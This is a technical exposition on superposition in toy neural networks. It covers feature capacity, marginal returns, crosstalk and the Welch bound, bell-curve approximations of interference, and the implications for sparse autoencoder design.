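The capacity of feature i is the fraction of a dimension that it occupies:

C_i = |w_i|^4 / sum over j of (w_i·w_j)^2

The sum includes j = i, so C_i is at most 1, and equals 1 only if w_i is at right angles to every other feature vector. A dropped feature has capacity 0. Each feature has capacity 1/2 in an opposed pair, 2/3 in a triangle, 3/4 in a tetrahedron and 2/5 in a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues call the same quantity feature dimensionality, and the features in their trained models cluster at these fractions.

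If the features are uncorrelated with equal variance and feature i is read out as w_i·h, then C_i is the fraction of the readout's variance that comes from feature i, and the rest is crosstalk. This interpretation holds only for a linear readout. For example, two rare features represented in opposite directions each have capacity 1/2, yet a ReLU recovers almost all of each feature's variance. Shi and colleagues therefore treat capacity as a geometric property that does not by itself determine how accurately a decoder recovers a feature. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses capacity, as a measure of how cleanly a network can distinguish a feature, to explain why networks forget earlier tasks when they learn new ones.

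The capacities add up to at most m. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, give a short proof. Let F = W W^T, and suppose the feature vectors span all m dimensions, so that F has an inverse. The best linear readout of feature i from h explains a fraction

ℓ_i = w_i^T F^(−1) w_i

of the feature's variance. The readout w_i·h, suitably rescaled, explains a fraction C_i. It cannot do better than the best one, so C_i ≤ ℓ_i. The sum of all ℓ_i is the trace of F^(−1)F, which is the m × m identity matrix, so it equals m. If the vectors span fewer dimensions, the same argument gives that smaller number as the limit.

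### Marginal returns

Now suppose the loss depends on the feature vectors only through the capacities. The task is to minimise L(C_1, …, C_n) with every C_i between 0 and 1 and a total of m. The marginal return of feature i is −∂L/∂C_i, the rate at which the loss falls as the feature gets more capacity. At the best allocation, there is a single number μ, the price of capacity, such that

- C_i = 0 requires a marginal return of at most μ;
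- 0 < C_i < 1 requires a marginal return of exactly μ;
- C_i = 1 requires a marginal return of at least μ.

If any of these conditions failed, moving a little capacity from a feature with a lower return to one with a higher return would reduce the loss.

These conditions do not guarantee a minimum. Suppose the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each feature, and two partly represented features have the same marginal return μ. If returns increase with capacity, moving a little capacity from one to the other lowers the loss, because the receiving feature gains slightly more than μ per unit and the other loses slightly less. Further transfers help even more, until one of the two has capacity 0 or 1. At a minimum, therefore, at most one feature can be partly represented. Since the total capacity m is a whole number and all the other features have capacity 0 or 1, that feature must too,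 so increasing returns rule out superposition.

With diminishing returns, moving capacity between features with equal marginal returns raises the loss, so these features should share capacity. A feature may still get no capacity if even the first bit would return less than μ, the marginal return of the features that share. It may also get a whole dimension if even the last bit returns more than μ. Superposition therefore requires both diminishing returns and features of roughly similar importance.

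### A network that can be solved

Scherlis and colleagues found a small network whose loss can be written exactly in terms of capacities. Its features are independent, with mean 0, variance 1 and kurtosis κ. Each of its m hidden units computes a weighted sum of the features and squares it. The output is the sum of these squares plus a constant b, and the network has to match a weighted sum of the squared features:

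output = |Wx|^2 + b

target = sum over i of v_i x_i^2

The positive number v_i is the importance of feature i. Expanding the output gives a term |w_i|^2 x_i^2 for each feature and a product (w_i·w_j) x_i x_j for each ordered pair of different features. The target has no such products, so they are the crosstalk. The best b removes the average error, and the remaining terms are uncorrelated. Since x_i^2 has variance κ − 1 and x_i x_j has variance 1, the mean squared error is

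L = (κ − 1) × sum over i of (|w_i|^2 − v_i)^2 + 2 × sum over i ≠ j of (w_i·w_j)^2

A higher kurtosis κ increases the penalty for errors in the wanted terms but doesn't change the penalty for crosstalk. Rare features have high kurtosis. If a feature is active with probability p and its active values are uniform on an interval centred on zero, κ = 9/(5p). A normally distributed feature has κ = 3.

The definition of capacity turns the crosstalk into a sum over single features. Write q_i for |w_i|^2. The squared overlaps of feature i with all others add up to q_i^2/C_i − q_i^2, so

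L = sum over i of [(κ − 1)(q_i − v_i)^2 + 2q_i^2(1/C_i − 1)]

For a given capacity, the best squared length is q_i = (κ − 1)v_i C_i / (2 + (κ − 3)C_i). Substituting it leaves a loss that depends only on capacities:

L = sum over i of 2(κ − 1)v_i^2 (1 − C_i) / (2 + (κ − 3)C_i)

A dropped feature contributes (κ − 1)v_i^2, and a feature with its own dimension contributes nothing. Differentiating gives the marginal return

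−∂L/∂C_i = 2(κ − 1)^2 v_i^2 / (2 + (κ − 3)C_i)^2

Capacity appears only in the denominator, multiplied by κ − 3. If κ is above 3, the denominator grows with C_i and returns diminish. If κ is below 3, returns increase, so the m most important features get a dimension each and the rest get none. At κ = 3 the return is 2v_i^2 at every capacity, which leads to the same allocation, except that if several features tie in importance for the last dimensions, any division among them is equally good. Superposition therefore never lowers the loss when κ ≤ 3.

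For κ above 3, making the marginal returns equal gives

C_i = [(κ − 1)v_i/λ − 2] / (κ − 3)

with values below 0 replaced by 0 and values above 1 replaced by 1. The number λ, which equals √(μ/2), is the same for all features and takes whatever value makes the total equal m. The network gives a full dimension to features with v_i of at least λ and ignores those with v_i of at most 2λ/(κ − 1). At κ = 9 the features that share are those with importances between λ/4 and λ.

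### Six features in three dimensions

Take n = 6, m = 3 and κ = 9, which corresponds to p = 0.2 for the uniform values above. Five features have importance 1 and the sixth has importance V. If all six are partly represented, adding up their capacities and setting the total to 3 gives λ = 4(5 + V)/15. The sixth feature's capacity is then

C = 5V/(5 + V) − 1/3

At V = 1 this feature's capacity is 1/2, as it must be when six identical features share three dimensions. It rises from 0 at V = 5/14 ≈ 0.36 to 1 at V = 20/11 ≈ 1.82, while the capacity of each other feature falls from 0.6 to 0.4. With all importances equal, the loss is 9.6, compared with 24 if the network gives three features a dimension each and drops the others.

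In general, the sixth feature gets no capacity when V is at most 2(n − 1)/[(κ − 3)m + 2(n − 1)], and a full dimension when V is at least (κ − 1)(n − 1)/[(κ − 3)(m − 1) + 2(n − 1)]. For six features in three dimensions:

| Kurtosis κ | Corresponding p | Ignored below V = | Fully represented above V = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 1.82 |
| 18 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 2.13 |
| 180 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 2.46 |

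As κ grows, the lower boundary approaches zero and the upper boundary approaches (n − 1)/(m − 1) = 2.5. A feature at least 2.5 times as important as the others gets its own dimension no matter how rare the features are.

Squaring V makes these boundaries comparable with those of the ReLU model, because the loss from dropping a feature is proportional to v_i^2 in this model and to I_i in the ReLU model. The range of V from 0.36 to 1.82 corresponds to importances I from about 0.13 to 3.3.

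When κ is above 3, the sixth feature's capacity changes continuously with V and has a kink at each boundary. When κ is 3 or less, it jumps from 0 to 1 at V = 1. Scherlis and colleagues compare this to physical systems in which a line of first-order transitions ends, beyond which the change is continuous.

### Do trained networks divide capacity this way?

Scherlis and colleagues trained the quadratic network for many combinations of importance and sparsity, and the measured capacities agreed with the calculated diagram. They repeated the experiment with ReLU and with GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU, changing the function in both the target and the network. The diagrams kept the same general shape. Capacity switched sharply from 0 to 1 when features were often active, but passed through a region of partial representation when they were rarer. The qualitative prediction therefore does not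 depend on the square function, although the formulas for the boundaries do.

They also trained the autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues with the same three functions. It too had a sharp switch for frequent features and superposition for rare ones, but its region of superposition was wider and less smooth. In much of that region, the varied feature's capacity stayed close to 1/2, as it would in an opposed pair, instead of rising steadily with importance. With six features in three dimensions, the autoencoder sometimes kept a feature in superposition even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the others. This conflicts with the quadratic theory, which gives such a feature its own dimension once V reaches 2.5.

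### Weight matrices that use all the capacity

The proof that capacities sum to at most m also shows which matrices reach the limit. Every feature must have C_i = ℓ_i, so w_i·h must already be the best linear readout up to scale. This happens exactly when w_i is an eigenvector of F. Eigenvectors with different eigenvalues are orthogonal, so the features fall into mutually orthogonal blocks. Within each block, the vectors form a tight frame, meaning they cover all directions equally.

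For example, Ivanov and colleagues place three features in a triangle in a plane and two opposite features along the third axis. F has eigenvalue 3/2 in the plane and 2 along the axis. For unit vectors, capacity is one divided by the eigenvalue, so each feature in the triangle has capacity 2/3 and each feature in the pair has capacity 1/2. The five capacities add up to 3.

In any such block, C_i equals |w_i|^2 divided by the block's eigenvalue, and the capacities add up to the block's number of dimensions. A single large block allows any division of capacity, but the division determines the relative lengths of all its vectors. Small blocks restrict the division because the capacities in each must add up to a whole number, but training can rescale each block independently.

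In the quadratic network, the best squared length of every partly represented feature is λC_i, so using one large block does not increase the loss. In the example with six features, a large block is usually the only option, because no smaller group of partly represented features has capacities that add up to a whole number unless V = 1. At V = 1, three opposed pairs would work equally well. The ReLU autoencoder more often forms small blocks. This may matter for interpretability, because a suitable rotation of a small block gives neurons that each respond to only a few features, whereas neurons in a large block respond to many.

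Ivanov and colleagues extend this description to matrices that don't use all the capacity. For each feature, they measure what share of |w_i|^2 lies in each eigenspace of F (the set of directions that F stretches by the same factor). The feature's capacity is then |w_i|^2 divided by the weighted average of the eigenvalues, with these shares as the weights. The overlap matrix W^T W has the same nonzero eigenvalues as F, but relabelling the features rearranges its entries and leaves F unchanged, so one can use F to find blocks without first knowing which features belong together.

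They trained 3,200 ReLU autoencoders with 1,024 equally important features, widths m from 16 to 512, and p from 1 down to 0.01. The total capacity was close to m throughout, but fell slightly short for the rarest features, whose vectors were also spread over more eigenspaces. From this they argue that trained toy models organise their features into tight frames.

A total close to m is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because random unit vectors can also come close. Their mean squared overlap is 1/m, so their total capacity is about nm/(n + m − 1). For 1,024 features, that is 99 percent of m at width 16 but only 67 percent at width 512. Near-full use of capacity is therefore little evidence of learning in the narrowest networks and much stronger evidence in the widest. Small departures from exact blocks also reduce capacity very little. Ivanov and colleagues prove a bound implying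 that a vector spread over eigenvalues within 10 percent of a central value has a capacity at most 1 percent below ℓ_i.

Capacity doesn't determine the shape of a block. Eight unit vectors have capacity 3/8 each whether they point to the corners of a cube or of a square antiprism, but Elhage and colleagues found only the antiprism. Ivanov and colleagues distinguish shapes by the symmetries of their overlap matrices. Their theorems describe matrices that use all the capacity but don't prove that training produces them.

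### The theory's assumptions

The calculation treats capacities and lengths as free choices, so its result is achievable only if vectors with those values exist. The Schur–Horn theorem guarantees that they do. *The fundamentals of Spectral Tetris frame constructions* (2014) explains that vectors with given lengths and given eigenvalues of W W^T exist if and only if the eigenvalues majorize the squared lengths. This means that the totals are equal and that, for every k, the k largest eigenvalues sum to at least as much as the k largest squared lengths. If there are m eigenvalues equal to 1 and the squared lengths equal the desired capacities, the condition holds whenever no capacity exceeds 1 and the capacities sum to m. Multiplying all the vectors by √λ then gives the lengths that the quadratic network needs. A feature with its own dimension can have any length, because it doesn't overlap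 with other features.

The assumption that the loss depends on overlaps only through capacities is exact for the quadratic network but fails for the ReLU autoencoder. For example, W = (1, −1) and W = (1, 1) both give each feature capacity 1/2, and the quadratic network has the same loss for both. In the ReLU autoencoder without biases, the first has no loss of order p, while the second has a loss of 2p/3, twice the loss from dropping a feature. The ReLU's advantage depends on the signs of the overlaps, which capacity discards by squaring them. This probably helps explain why the autoencoder's features stay near capacity 1/2, since opposed pairs are the only way to store 2m features without a loss of order p.

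The two networks also have different tasks. The autoencoder must return every feature separately, whereas the quadratic network computes one number without having to identify the active features. The quadratic network's kurtosis threshold therefore need not apply to the autoencoder, and Shi and colleagues caution against transferring it without checking the assumptions. In the two-feature ReLU model, for example, the opposed pair beats the dedicated solution for p up to 4/7, where the features' kurtosis κ is about 2.05, so superposition helps at some values of κ for which the quadratic theory rules it out.

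Guo and colleagues found that when features are identical, large ReLU autoencoders with a narrow bottleneck store some and drop others. If the loss were a sum of identical terms with diminishing returns, the optimal division would instead give each feature capacity m/n. The split would make sense if returns first increased and then diminished, because a feature would need a minimum amount of capacity before it was worth storing. When firing probabilities differ, the model tends to keep the more frequent features.

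## When can crosstalk be treated as random noise?

Capacity measures the average size of a feature's crosstalk, but with a ReLU the loss also depends on how often the crosstalk is positive and how large it gets. Nobody can track every overlap among thousands of features, but the bell-curve approximation of Guo and colleagues requires only the crosstalk's mean and variance.

### The mean and variance

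Let all feature vectors have length 1, and let K features other than feature i be active. Suppose they are a random selection, and their values are independent with mean v̄ and mean square q. The mean crosstalk on feature i is then K v̄ times the average overlap between w_i and the other vectors. This average is close to zero for random directions, and it is −1/(n − 1) if all the vectors add up to zero. The bias can cancel any constant shift, so the variance matters more:

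σ² = K × q × mean squared overlap

This leaves out one correction proportional to the square of the average overlap and another that is smaller than σ² by a factor of about K/n.

For random unit vectors, the mean squared overlap is 1/m. If we rotate the axes so that w_i lies along the first one, its overlap with another vector is that vector's first coordinate. The squares of a unit vector's m coordinates add up to 1, and for a random direction they all have the same average, so each averages 1/m. Random vectors therefore give σ² = Kq/m.

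### The Welch bound

Optimised vectors can do better, but only up to a limit. The mean squared overlap of n unit vectors in m dimensions is at least

(n − m) / (m(n − 1))

The proof uses the m eigenvalues λ of F = W W^T. They add up to n, the sum of the squared lengths. Their squares add up to the sum of all squared entries of W^T W, which consists of n ones on the diagonal and the squared overlaps elsewhere. So

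sum over i ≠ j of (w_i·w_j)² = (sum of λ²) − n

Because the eigenvalues sum to n, the sum of their squares is at least n²/m, with equality only when every eigenvalue equals n/m. The squared overlaps therefore add up to at least n²/m − n, and dividing by the n(n − 1) ordered pairs gives the bound. Equal eigenvalues mean that F = (n/m)I, so a set of unit vectors reaches the bound exactly when it is a tight frame.

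A tight frame multiplies the variance of the crosstalk by about 1 − m/n compared with random vectors. At n = 2m, this halves the variance and lowers the standard deviation by 29 percent. At n = 10m, it lowers the variance by only 10 percent and the standard deviation by 5 percent. Optimising the directions therefore hardly reduces the typical crosstalk when features greatly outnumber dimensions.

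A separate decoding matrix cannot reduce crosstalk below the bound either. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, prove the same bound for any linear readout that returns each feature at full strength. Without that condition, shrinking the readout could make the crosstalk arbitrarily small, but it would shrink the signal too.

### Random and flat spectra

Random-matrix theory describes the eigenvalues of F, which are also the nonzero eigenvalues of W^T W, for random vectors. When n and m are both large, they follow the Marchenko–Pastur law. They fill the range between

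λ₋ = (√(n/m) − 1)² and λ₊ = (√(n/m) + 1)²

with density √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πλ). At n = 10m the eigenvalues run from 4.7 to 17.3, whereas those of a tight frame all equal 10.

The mean and variance of this distribution are both n/m, so the squares of the m eigenvalues add up to n²/m + n. The total squared overlap is therefore n²/m, compared with n²/m − n for a tight frame. The extra crosstalk of random vectors comes entirely from the spread of the eigenvalues.

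Multiplying every feature vector by F^(−1/2) removes this spread. It shrinks the directions that the vectors cover too heavily and stretches the others, which turns any set of vectors that spans the space into a tight frame. For random vectors, the new lengths are almost equal. A decoder with its own weights can achieve the same reduction in crosstalk without changing the stored vectors.

### How high must the threshold be?

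Take n = 10,000 features, width m = 1,000 and K = 50, with active values uniform between 0 and 2, so that q = 4/3. For a tight frame,

σ² = 50 × (4/3) × 9,000 / (1,000 × 9,999) = 0.060

and the standard deviation is 0.245. For random vectors it is 0.258. An active feature has an average value of 1, about four standard deviations, so for a single output the signal is fairly easy to tell from the noise.

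However, there are 9,950 inactive outputs, and the crosstalk on each must stay below the threshold set by the negative bias. If the crosstalk follows a bell curve, the expected number of inactive outputs that exceed the threshold is:

| Threshold, in standard deviations | Threshold, as a feature value | Inactive outputs above it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4,975 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 1,579 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 226 |
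| 3 | 0.73 | 13 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.3 |

The probability that a bell-curve variable exceeds β standard deviations is at most e^(−β²/2). Among n outputs, the expected number above the threshold is then at most n e^(−β²/2), which falls below 1 once

β > √(2 log n)

where log is the natural logarithm. For 10,000 outputs this is 4.3, and for a million it is 5.3. The required factor grows very slowly with the number of features, but it is already large enough to matter here. A threshold of 4.3 standard deviations is 1.05, more than the average active value, so keeping every inactive output silent would also silence about half of the active ones.

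A model that minimises squared error can accept some small false outputs. Raising the threshold β reduces the error on the roughly n inactive outputs by a factor that scales roughly as e^(−β²/2), but adds an error proportional to β² on the K active ones. Guo and colleagues balance the two errors and find that the best threshold approaches √(2 log(n/K)) standard deviations when features are very rare. This formula gives 3.3 in the example, but the example is not close to that limit, and minimising their approximate loss numerically gives about 2.4. At a threshold of 2.4, roughly 80 inactive outputs are slightly positive for a typical input, but the bias and the ReLU together still remove 99.8 percent of the squared crosstalk on inactive outputs.

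### A case where the bell curve is exact

For one kind of random matrix, no approximation is needed. In *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) draw every entry of W independently from a bell curve with variance 1/m, so the feature vectors have lengths close to 1. Exactly K randomly chosen features are active, all with value 1. Let h = Wx be the vector in the bottleneck, and let H = |h|²/K, which is close to 1. The readouts w_i·h then have exactly this joint distribution:

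- active feature: H + σ(Z_i − Z̄)
- inactive feature: σZ_j

Here σ = √(KH/m), the Z's are independent standard normal variables, and Z̄ is the average of the K that belong to active features.

The proof fixes h and examines the remaining randomness. The inactive feature vectors are independent of h because they were not used to form it, so the inner product of each with h is normal with variance |h|²/m. The active vectors add up to h, so each is h/K plus a random remainder. The h/K part contributes |h|²/K = H to the readout. The remainders sum to zero, which is why Z̄ appears.

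For a fixed length of h, the crosstalk on inactive outputs is exactly normal and independent across outputs, even if only one feature is active. In a network with 9,950 inactive outputs, the crosstalk stays below 4.3 standard deviations on all of them for about 91 percent of inputs. Li and colleagues use this law to calculate how many dimensions a network needs to compute logical functions of stored features.

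The probabilities in this law are over a fresh draw of both W and the input. A trained network has one fixed W, and the law doesn't guarantee anything about the inputs to that matrix. Borobia and colleagues give the same caveat for their recovery theorem for random vectors.

### Where the approximation fails

Li and colleagues' argument for inactive outputs also works when the active values differ. The crosstalk is normal for a given length of h, but |h|² varies across inputs with the number of active features and their values. Averaging over inputs therefore mixes narrow and wide bell curves, which produces heavier tails, especially when few features are active. For random vectors and values uniform between 0 and 2, the kurtosis of the crosstalk is about 3 + 5.4/K, compared with 3 for a bell curve. It is 3.1 at K = 50, 4.1 at K = 5 and 8.4 at K = 1. At K = 1, more than a third of inputs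 have no active features, so their crosstalk is exactly zero.

Even when the excess is small, the bell-curve approximation is less accurate far from the centre. At K = 50, the probability that crosstalk exceeds two standard deviations is only about 2 percent higher than for a bell curve, but the probability that it exceeds four is about twice as high. The approximation is therefore much more reliable for estimating the squared error, which depends mostly on moderate crosstalk, than for estimating how often every inactive output stays silent.

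When overlaps are structured, a bell curve can be the wrong model of crosstalk at any K. For example, n = 2m features can be arranged as opposed pairs, with the pairs at right angles to one another. This is a tight frame, so the average crosstalk variance is the same as for any other tight frame of that size. But the crosstalk on a feature comes only from its partner and is never positive. If the members of each pair point in the same direction instead, the squared overlaps stay the same, but no decoder can tell the two members apart. Borobia and colleagues use such duplicated vectors to show that reaching the Welch bound does not make a set of vectors useful.

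Ivanitskiy and colleagues avoid assuming a bell curve by using Bernstein's inequality, which bounds the tails of a sum of independent terms of limited size. For unit vectors in a tight frame and features that are either 0 or 1, the probability that the crosstalk differs from its mean by at least t is at most

2 exp(−(t²/2) / (K/m + μt/3))

where μ is the largest overlap in absolute value. If μt/3 is much smaller than K/m, this is the tail of a bell curve with variance K/m. If μt/3 is larger, because few features are active or a few overlaps are big, the bound falls only exponentially in t, and the guarantee is much weaker.

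Correlations between features matter when features that are active together also have overlaps of the same sign with feature i. Suppose ten features each overlap with feature i by 0.03 and all have value 1 when active. If they are active in different inputs, each adds only 0.03 to the crosstalk. If they are always active together, they add 0.3 at once, which is more than a standard deviation in the worked example. If the overlaps are random, their signs are random too, so the contributions tend to cancel even when the features are active together.

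Crosstalk is worst when the active features are chosen to interfere with one output. Li and colleagues show that it can then grow in proportion to K instead of √K. With random vectors and the sizes used above, the 50 features that overlap most with a given feature have an average overlap of about 0.09. If all 50 are active with value 1, their crosstalk is about 4.6, or 18 standard deviations.

Training can also change the distribution of crosstalk. In Guo and colleagues' networks, training adjusts the overlaps so that large positive crosstalk is rarer than a bell curve predicts. The bell-curve estimate of the loss is therefore slightly too high.

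### Is the noise the same for every feature?

A single σ for all features also assumes that crosstalk is spread evenly. Borobia and colleagues test this with ℓ_i, the fraction of a feature's variance that the best linear readout explains, which statisticians call leverage. They show that when this readout returns feature i at full strength, its squared overlaps with all other features add up to

1/ℓ_i − 1

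The leverages add up to m, so the total crosstalk reaches its minimum, the Welch bound, when every leverage equals m/n. Any excess over the bound comes from uneven leverage.

They measured this excess in 40 published matrices with unit-length columns. Twenty-four came from sparse autoencoders, which break down a language model's internal activations into many rarely active features, and 16 came from layers of a language model. The crosstalk under the best readout was between 0.6 and 20 percent above the Welch bound. For random matrices of the same shapes it was at most 0.05 percent above, so being close to the bound is little evidence of learning, as with total capacity in narrow networks.

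Features can differ greatly in noise even when total crosstalk is only 20 percent above the bound. If half of the features had leverage 40 percent above the average and the other half 40 percent below, total crosstalk would be about 19 percent above the bound when n is much larger than m. But the features with low leverage would have 2.3 times the noise variance of the others.

The unevenness seems to come from what the language model has learned. Borobia and colleagues compared autoencoders trained on ten layers of a small language model with autoencoders trained in the same way on a randomly initialised copy. The excess was only 0.4 to 0.7 percent for the random copy, and was larger for the trained model in all ten layers. However, they tested only one pair of models. Their measurements also include directions for features that never become active. These directions change the leverage of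 the others without affecting what the autoencoder does.

The training loss can have a far larger effect. Borobia and colleagues trained small networks with two features per dimension, and those trained on squared error had crosstalk 19 to 32 times the Welch bound. Some of their features had much shorter vectors than the rest, and hence very low leverage. Networks trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, stayed within 0.1 percent of the bound. A single noise level would describe the crosstalk in the networks trained on squared error very poorly.

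Uneven noise can still be useful when some features are active more often than others. Guo and colleagues extend their model to this case by giving each feature its own noise variance, approximately Kq/(nℓ_i) for unit vectors when m is much smaller than n. Minimising the loss gives the more frequent features higher leverage and so less crosstalk, and the total loss is lower than with equal leverage. The calculation assumes that firing probabilities differ only slightly and that each feature's overlaps are spread over all the others, regardless of how often those are active.

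## Can symmetry solve the model when there are very many features?

If all features are equally frequent and equally important, relabelling them doesn't change the data, so one might guess that a trained network treats them all alike. Cowsik and colleagues used this guess to solve the model for large n. Their networks compress with one matrix and expand with another, but the output depends only on the product of the two, an n × n matrix M of rank at most m. In the standard model, M = W^T W.

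Features cannot be exactly interchangeable in M. If they were, every diagonal entry would equal some value a and every off-diagonal entry some value c. Such a matrix has n − 1 eigenvalues equal to a − c, so its rank is at least n − 1 unless a = c. A narrow bottleneck rules out a rank that high, and a = c is useless because every output would receive the same signal. The off-diagonal entries therefore have to vary, and only their statistics can be the same for every feature.

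### Reducing the network to three numbers

Suppose every diagonal entry of M equals a and every bias equals b. Output i is then

ReLU(a(x_i + ν_i) + b), where ν_i = (1/a) × sum over j ≠ i of M_ij x_j

The crosstalk ν_i is on the same scale as the feature's own value. It is independent of x_i because the features are independent of one another. If it follows a bell curve whose mean the bias absorbs, its standard deviation σ describes it completely, so the loss per feature depends only on a, b and σ. It splits into a part for inactive features and a part for active ones, whose value u is uniform between 0 and 1:

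L = (1 − p) L_off + p L_on

L_off = average of ReLU(aν + b)²

L_on = average of (u − ReLU(a(u + ν) + b))²

Training can set a and b freely, but the rank of M limits how small it can make σ. The lowest achievable loss rises with σ.

### Evidence from trained networks

Cowsik and colleagues trained networks until the average loss over 100 batches stopped falling, then examined M. In an example with 512 features and p = 4.5%, the diagonal entries are 1.29 ± 0.01 and the biases are −0.18 ± 0.01 (± one standard deviation across features). The off-diagonal entries are much smaller, average about zero and look like noise.

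They repeated the measurements across the range of p and m/n for increasing n. At n = 128, the diagonal entries still vary widely when p and m/n are both small. This variation shrinks as n grows, and the variation in the biases generally shrinks too. By n = 8192, the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries is nearly the same in every row.

To test whether the crosstalk follows a bell curve, they computed a ratio from Lyapunov's version of the central limit theorem:

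Λ = the largest value over rows i of (sum over j ≠ i of |M_ij|³) / (sum over j ≠ i of M_ij²)^(3/2)

Λ is 1 if some row has a single nonzero off-diagonal entry, and about 1/√n if all entries have similar size. In the trained networks, Λ fell towards 0 as n grew, so no small group of entries dominates any row.

This test covers only the weights. The full Lyapunov ratio also depends on the distribution of the features, most of which are zero on any given input. When p is small, this multiplies Λ by about 1.3/√p, so the full ratio is about 1.3/√K for entries of similar size. With n = 8192 and p = 0.001, Λ could be as low as 0.011 while the full ratio is 0.45. The bell curve therefore requires many active features, not just many features in total.

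### How small can the crosstalk be?

Rescale M so that its diagonal entries are 1. The eigenvalue argument behind the Welch bound then carries over, with one extra step because M need not be symmetric. A rotation can bring M into upper-triangular form without changing the sum of its squared entries. The eigenvalues then lie on the diagonal, and anything above the diagonal only adds to the sum. As before, the squared off-diagonal entries then add up to at least n²/m − n, or n/m − 1 per row on average. Each feature has variance p/3 − p²/4, so on average over the rows

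σ² ≥ (4p − 3p²)/12 × (n/m − 1)

Equality requires M to be symmetric with m equal nonzero eigenvalues, which means that the feature vectors form a tight frame.

For p = 0.045 and n/m = 4, the first factor is 0.0145 and the second is 3, so σ is at least √0.0435 ≈ 0.21. Minimising the reduced loss numerically at the smallest possible σ gives these values for p = 0.045:

| Features per dimension, n/m | σ | Best a | Best b | Loss per feature | Loss of the linear model |
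|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.09 | 1.21 | −0.18 | 0.0008 | 0.0048 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 1.28 | −0.26 | 0.0016 | 0.0072 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 1.29 | −0.45 | 0.0049 | 0.0109 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.75 | −0.40 | 0.0107 | 0.0130 |

Dropping a feature gives a loss of 0.0145. At four features per dimension, the network's loss is about a third of that, and nearly four fifths of it comes from active features. Cowsik and colleagues don't give the width of the network with diagonal 1.29 and bias −0.18, but these values fit two or fewer features per dimension much better than four.

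### Weights that reach the bound

To show that the bound is achievable, Cowsik and colleagues built weights by hand from a Hadamard matrix, a square matrix of +1s and −1s whose rows are at right angles to one another. When n is a power of 2, one can number the rows and columns from 0 in binary and count the positions where both numbers have a 1. The entry is +1 if the count is even and −1 if it is odd. (The rule printed in the paper uses "exclusive or" instead, which would give a matrix of rank 1.) For n = 4 the rows are

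(1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1), (1, −1, −1, 1)

We choose m of the n rows at random. Feature vector i consists of the i-th entry of each chosen row, divided by √m. Every vector has length 1. Because the rows are orthogonal, the m nonzero eigenvalues of the overlap matrix all equal n/m, so the bound holds with equality.

The overlap between features i and j depends only on which binary digits of i and j differ. Each row of the overlap matrix therefore contains the same numbers in a different order, and every output has exactly the same distribution of crosstalk. A plot of the matrix for n = 256 and m = 40 shows a fractal pattern resembling a Persian rug, which gives the paper its name.

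The choice of rows matters a great deal. With n = 4 and m = 2, the first two rows give features 1 and 3 the same vector, and features 2 and 4 the same vector, so no decoder could tell the features in each pair apart. The second and third rows give two pairs of opposite vectors. Both choices reach the bound, but neither produces noise-like crosstalk. Choosing at random from many rows usually avoids such regularities.

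With a and b chosen numerically, the constructed weights have essentially the same loss as trained networks across the widths that Cowsik and colleagues plot. The two sets of weights differ greatly in fine structure, so the match is good evidence that the loss of these networks depends on little besides a, b and σ. The match also means that training does about as well as the best network that treats all features equally and whose crosstalk follows a bell curve.

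### Two regimes of loss

For rare features and m well below n, the smallest σ² is about pn/(3m), or K/(3m). The loss therefore depends mainly on the ratio of the number of active features, K, to the width, m.

If m is much smaller than K, or equivalently m/n is much smaller than p, the crosstalk is far larger than any feature's value. The readouts then contain almost no usable information, so the best output for each feature is close to its mean. The loss per feature is p/3 up to terms of order p², about the same as for a dropped feature.

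If m is much larger than K, σ is small. Cowsik and colleagues bound the loss in this regime by trying a = 1 and a bias of −βσ.

- On an inactive feature, the mean squared error is at most (σ²/2)e^(−β²/2). Setting β = √(2 log(1/p)) makes this at most pσ²/2.
- On an active feature, the crosstalk adds about σ² and the bias adds β²σ², which is 2σ² log(1/p). Values too small to exceed the bias add an error of order (βσ)³, which is negligible when βσ is small enough.

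Active features occur with probability p, so the total is at most of order pσ² log(1/p), or

p² (n/m) log(1/p)

The loss is thus proportional to p in a very narrow network but nearly proportional to p² in a wide one. In trained networks, the loss begins to fall steeply when m/n is around p, which does not happen in the linear model.

Guo and colleagues later worked out the constant for the ReLU model. For values between 0 and 1, their result becomes

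L ≈ (p²n / 6m) log(1/p)

The constant is smaller than with the trial choice a = 1 because slightly longer feature vectors reduce the loss from the bias to a quarter. The loss is about (K/2m) log(1/p) times the loss from dropping a feature. With n = 10,000, K = 50 and m = 1,000, this factor is 13 percent, compared with 90 percent for the linear model. The trained networks follow both regimes. The formula is accurate only when log(1/p) is large. For p = 0.045 and n/m = 4, it gives 0.0042, whereas minimising the reduced loss numerically gives 0.0049.

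### Would a different activation function help?

Suppose a decoder were given the set of active features. For each active feature, its only information about u would still be y = u + ν. The best estimate of u is the average of u given y, and the mean squared error of that estimate is the variance of u given y. If y is at least σ away from both 0 and 1, u given y follows a bell curve of width σ around y, cut off at 0 and 1. Its variance is at least some fixed fraction of σ², so the loss per feature is at least a constant times pσ², which is of order p²n/m.

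No function that acts on each output separately can do better than this decoder, and neither can a rule that selects which outputs to keep, such as keeping only the k largest. Cowsik and colleagues conclude in their abstract that such changes could improve on the ReLU by at most a constant factor, but their upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of log(1/p).

When σ is very small, the informed decoder's loss approaches pσ², while the ReLU's loss, even with the best bias and vector length, is about 3.4 times that at p = 0.001 and 6.3 times at p = 10^−6. Rarer features require a more negative bias, which subtracts more from every active value. A hard threshold avoids this subtraction by passing large readouts unchanged and setting the rest to zero. Its loss approaches pσ² if the network is wide enough that few active values fall below the threshold. A better activation function can therefore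 reduce the loss by a factor that grows slowly as features become rarer, but it cannot remove the crosstalk on active features.

### What this implies for sparse autoencoders

The encoder of a sparse autoencoder does the same task as the second half of the toy model, usually with one linear map, a bias and an elementwise function. Cowsik and colleagues infer that the encoder's main error is in the values of active features, and that gating the outputs or keeping only the k largest won't fix this. They argue that better sparse autoencoders need a different architecture.

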